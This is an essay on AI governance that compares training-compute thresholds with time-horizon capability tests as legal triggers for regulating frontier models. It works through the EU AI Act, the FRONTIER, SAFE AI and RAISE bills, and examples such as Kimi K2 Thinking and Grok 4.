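In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. Governments had also given little scientific justification for the thresholds they chose. Hooker suggests thresholds that adjust as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

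*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations of training today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that developers increasingly improve results by using more compute for inference, which means running a model after training. A model below a training-compute threshold can then match one above it by working on each problem for longer. In the Lyptus hacking tests, a larger token budget alone more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon. Ord also notes that inference costs money every time, which limits how many people can use the extra ability. This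 somewhat reduces the concern about mass misuse, but not about misuse by a well-funded developer or state.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, gets around compute thresholds too. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation's compute cost more than $5 million.

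Two real models show how large the mismatch can be. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes on its original suite for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in November 2025. According to Moonshot, the base model Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives

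6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times the figure for Kimi. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is between the two, so the Act presumes high-impact capabilities for Claude but not for Kimi. Kimi's figure leaves out the later training that taught it to reason at length, but that training would have needed more than twice the base model's compute to bring the total to the threshold.

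A model can also use far more training compute than another without having a proportionally longer time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 170 times as many as Kimi K2. Grok 4's time horizon was one hour and 50 minutes, only twice as long as Kimi K2's.

A time-horizon trigger would have treated Kimi and Claude alike, which seems right if the concern is autonomous software work. But a one-hour trigger would have been unenforceable, because METR's interval for Kimi's time horizon ran from 25 to 100 minutes. An eight-hour trigger would have exempted all three models, including Grok 4, which is well above California's training compute threshold.

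### The two measures compared

| Requirement | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer know in advance? | Yes, from the training plan | No, only a forecast |
| What does checking cost? | Very little | About a thousand runs, plus new tasks as models improve |
| How precise is it? | Within about 30% | Often within a factor of two, and worse near the suite ceiling |
| What does an auditor need? | Records of chips, time and data | The model, a task suite and people who can run it |
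| Does it reflect better algorithms and distillation? | No | Yes |
| Does it reflect more compute at inference? | No | Yes, if testers allow the same budget |
| Does it catch a small model that gives dangerous advice? | No | No |

Auditing is the hardest of these problems for a time-horizon trigger. Testers have to keep the tasks secret so that developers don't train on them, but a developer facing a penalty will want to see them, because the result could have depended on one broken task or an unsuitable scaffold. A court could let an independent expert inspect the tasks under a confidentiality order, or have a second laboratory repeat the test. But few organisations can run such a test, and they often depend on developers for access to the models.

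The time horizon is easier to check than training compute in one case, when a foreign developer releases a model that anyone can download. If Moonshot has no office in the country, a regulator can't demand its computing records and has to trust whatever the company publishes. But the regulator can download the model and test it without asking anyone. For such models, a capability test may be the only trigger that a regulator can apply independently.

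Developers can game both measures. A developer can stop training just below a compute threshold and spend the rest of its budget on better data and inference. The model may be just as dangerous, in which case the law has changed how the company trains without making anyone safer. An official tester can prevent most of the gaming of time horizons discussed earlier, but auditing can't prevent this way of avoiding a compute threshold, because the model really did use less compute.

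### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress proposed several new triggers in 2026. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a compute threshold and then sorts developers by size. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.

The July text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure, 10²⁶. Drafters would have many more chances to make mistakes in a clause about time horizons, which would need to specify a success rate, a suite version, a token budget and a rule for handling cheating.

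| Tier in the July text | Condition, over the preceding 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report at release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

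Each of the two upper tiers requires both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on research and sold nothing would therefore be in neither, although it might have stronger models than any company with customers. This is a strange gap, since METR worries most about how developers use their models internally. Dropping the revenue condition above a certain level of spending would close it.

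The bill also lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms when doing so, but these advances make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold. The upward-only rule makes more sense as protection for small companies, because cheaper hardware will bring more of them above 10²⁶ each year.

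Critics of a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October also worried about small companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and that the investor David Sacks expected the threshold to cover much of Silicon Valley eventually. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release. The two complaints are compatible, because a law can cover many companies and still require little of each.

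Two bills stricter than the FRONTIER Act followed in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing system in which advanced models need approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the draft as a set of requirements for frontier AI. Neither source mentions a compute or time-horizon threshold for deciding which models are covered.

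A horizon seems most useful for a provision in the SAFE AI Act that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A horizon would provide the unit needed to limit growth in capabilities. For example, CAISI could forbid a developer from more than doubling its longest horizon in six months. At the present rate, it roughly triples in that time.

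A company would find a limit on time horizon hard to obey because it can't know how long a new model's horizon will be until it has trained the model. A limit on training compute is much easier to follow and enforce, even if better algorithms make it less effective. CAISI could limit compute before training and measure time horizons afterwards to check whether progress had slowed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) sets no numerical threshold, and the head of NIST, the federal standards agency, decides which systems are frontier systems. A developer that wants NIST to test a frontier system before release must agree to disclose, on request, how much AI contributed to building it, including work that no person reviewed. The tests must cover the system's ability to do AI research. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides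 Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the government currently can't track how fast this ability is growing inside companies. The bill covers the kind of evidence METR collected at Anthropic, which was more informative about research automation than a time horizon. But a developer that signs no testing agreement has no duties under the bill.

### Triggers based on the developer or on ability

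The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed regulating companies instead of models and provided sample statutory language for a trigger based on the developer. A natural measure is how much a company spends on AI research. Carnegie argues that rules based on model characteristics go out of date quickly, and that much of a system's ability now comes from its scaffold and the computing power used to run it. Regulating the company covers all of its models, including those it never releases.

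Spending is easy to audit, and a company knows it in advance. But it is only loosely related to how dangerous a particular model is. A spending trigger would miss a small company that fine-tuned a powerful downloadable model for hacking, and it would cover a large company whose models were mediocre. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers resemble a spending trigger, but a company enters them only if it has also crossed the compute threshold.

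Other proposals base the trigger on what a model can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require its own safeguards. The government, instead of developers, would therefore set the thresholds for each domain. Time horizon could help define the level for loss of control, but it has no obvious use in defining the one for biological weapons.

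The EU's definition already takes capability into account. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can amend the numerical threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California only has to reassess its definitions each year. A relative definition keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it has the same fault as a screening threshold that rises with the frontier, because older models drop out of its scope while they are still dangerous.

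The Commission has also had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Its 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of a third of the original model's training compute for the modification, but a company could change a model's behaviour a great deal with much less. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models Based on Behavioural Changes*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), examines the alternative of looking at what the modified model does. Time horizon could be one of the measures compared, so that a fine-tuned agent whose horizon had doubled would need a new assessment.

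A rule based on ability is also useless as a trigger if it isn't public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" but did not publish it. A company outside the discussions can't easily tell whether its next model would be covered.

### Whether any law uses a horizon

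None of the four laws in force or about to take effect uses a time horizon as a trigger, and neither does the FRONTIER Act or the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. METR did present its time-horizon trend to the US government in 2025, in a comment on the planned AI Action Plan, and extrapolated that AI systems would handle month-long tasks within five years. It used the trend to explain how fast AI was improving and didn't propose it as a legal threshold.

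The EU comes closest to using time horizon as a legal trigger. An annex to the AI Act lists "level of autonomy" among the factors the Commission may consider when it adds a model to the systemic-risk class, so the Commission could cite a long horizon as evidence without any change to the law. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models also includes long-horizon planning among the abilities that developers should examine as possible sources of systemic risk, but it doesn't specify a number of hours.

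### Compute to enter, tests to set the duties

A law can use compute or spending to determine which developers it covers, and then use tests to determine what each of them has to do. This resembles the two-stage testing that developers already do, except that the first stage doesn't require a test.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an early version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code and model weights on request. The bill's text on Congress.wiki also calls for a plan for permanent standards and licensing, based on what the tests found about dangers such as self-replication and scheming. Officials would have learned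 which abilities matter before writing rules about them. The compute threshold would have been harder to change, because any new definition required a joint resolution of Congress.

The FRONTIER Act's compute and size conditions determine who must have a safety framework, but the developer picks the capability thresholds in it. For the largest companies, an outside organisation assesses whether the framework is adequate. To get a licence, that organisation must tell the government which benchmarks and methods it will use and how it will keep them up to date, and it can lose the licence if technology makes them obsolete. An assessor could include a time horizon in its plan, but it would have to replace the task suite before models reached the longest time horizon the suite can measure.

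This arrangement avoids much of the trouble with a horizon trigger because regulators can easily use training compute to decide whether the law applies. A company then can't escape every duty by disputing whether its model's horizon is 15 hours or 25. The horizon only helps determine how strict those duties are. For example, a developer whose agent has a horizon above eight hours might have to monitor the agent's internal use, while the biological tests apply to every covered model whatever its horizon.

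A combined rule still fails if its compute threshold is wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking was below both the European and American thresholds, so the second stage would never have tested it. The law therefore also needs to let a regulator cover a model because of what it can do, as EU law already does. A regulator could run a shortened horizon test and a few cheap biology and hacking tests on popular downloadable models, then examine the strong ones more closely. The small virus model would still need a separate compute threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in Biden's order.

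The law should also let providers seek an exemption for a model that meets the trigger, but a short time horizon can't be enough to get one. A European provider that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk could use a ten-minute horizon as good evidence that its model won't automate AI research, but it would be very weak evidence about the risk from the model's advice on weapons.

The details of a horizon rule also have to be easy to change. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that passing legislation is generally harder and takes more resources than issuing a regulation, which favours letting an agency set the task suite and the number of hours. But even regulations may be too slow. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication, and the Under Secretary has to review the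 thresholds only every two years. At its present growth rate, the horizon would increase about a hundredfold between reviews.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. If the trend continued, time horizons would double five times in that period, taking the best models from about 40 hours to almost 1,300. Any threshold in hours that Congress chose today would be far below the best models' time horizons when it took effect. A compute threshold is also slow to update, but it loses accuracy much more gradually. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, better algorithms would weaken it by a factor of about five over the same 18 months.
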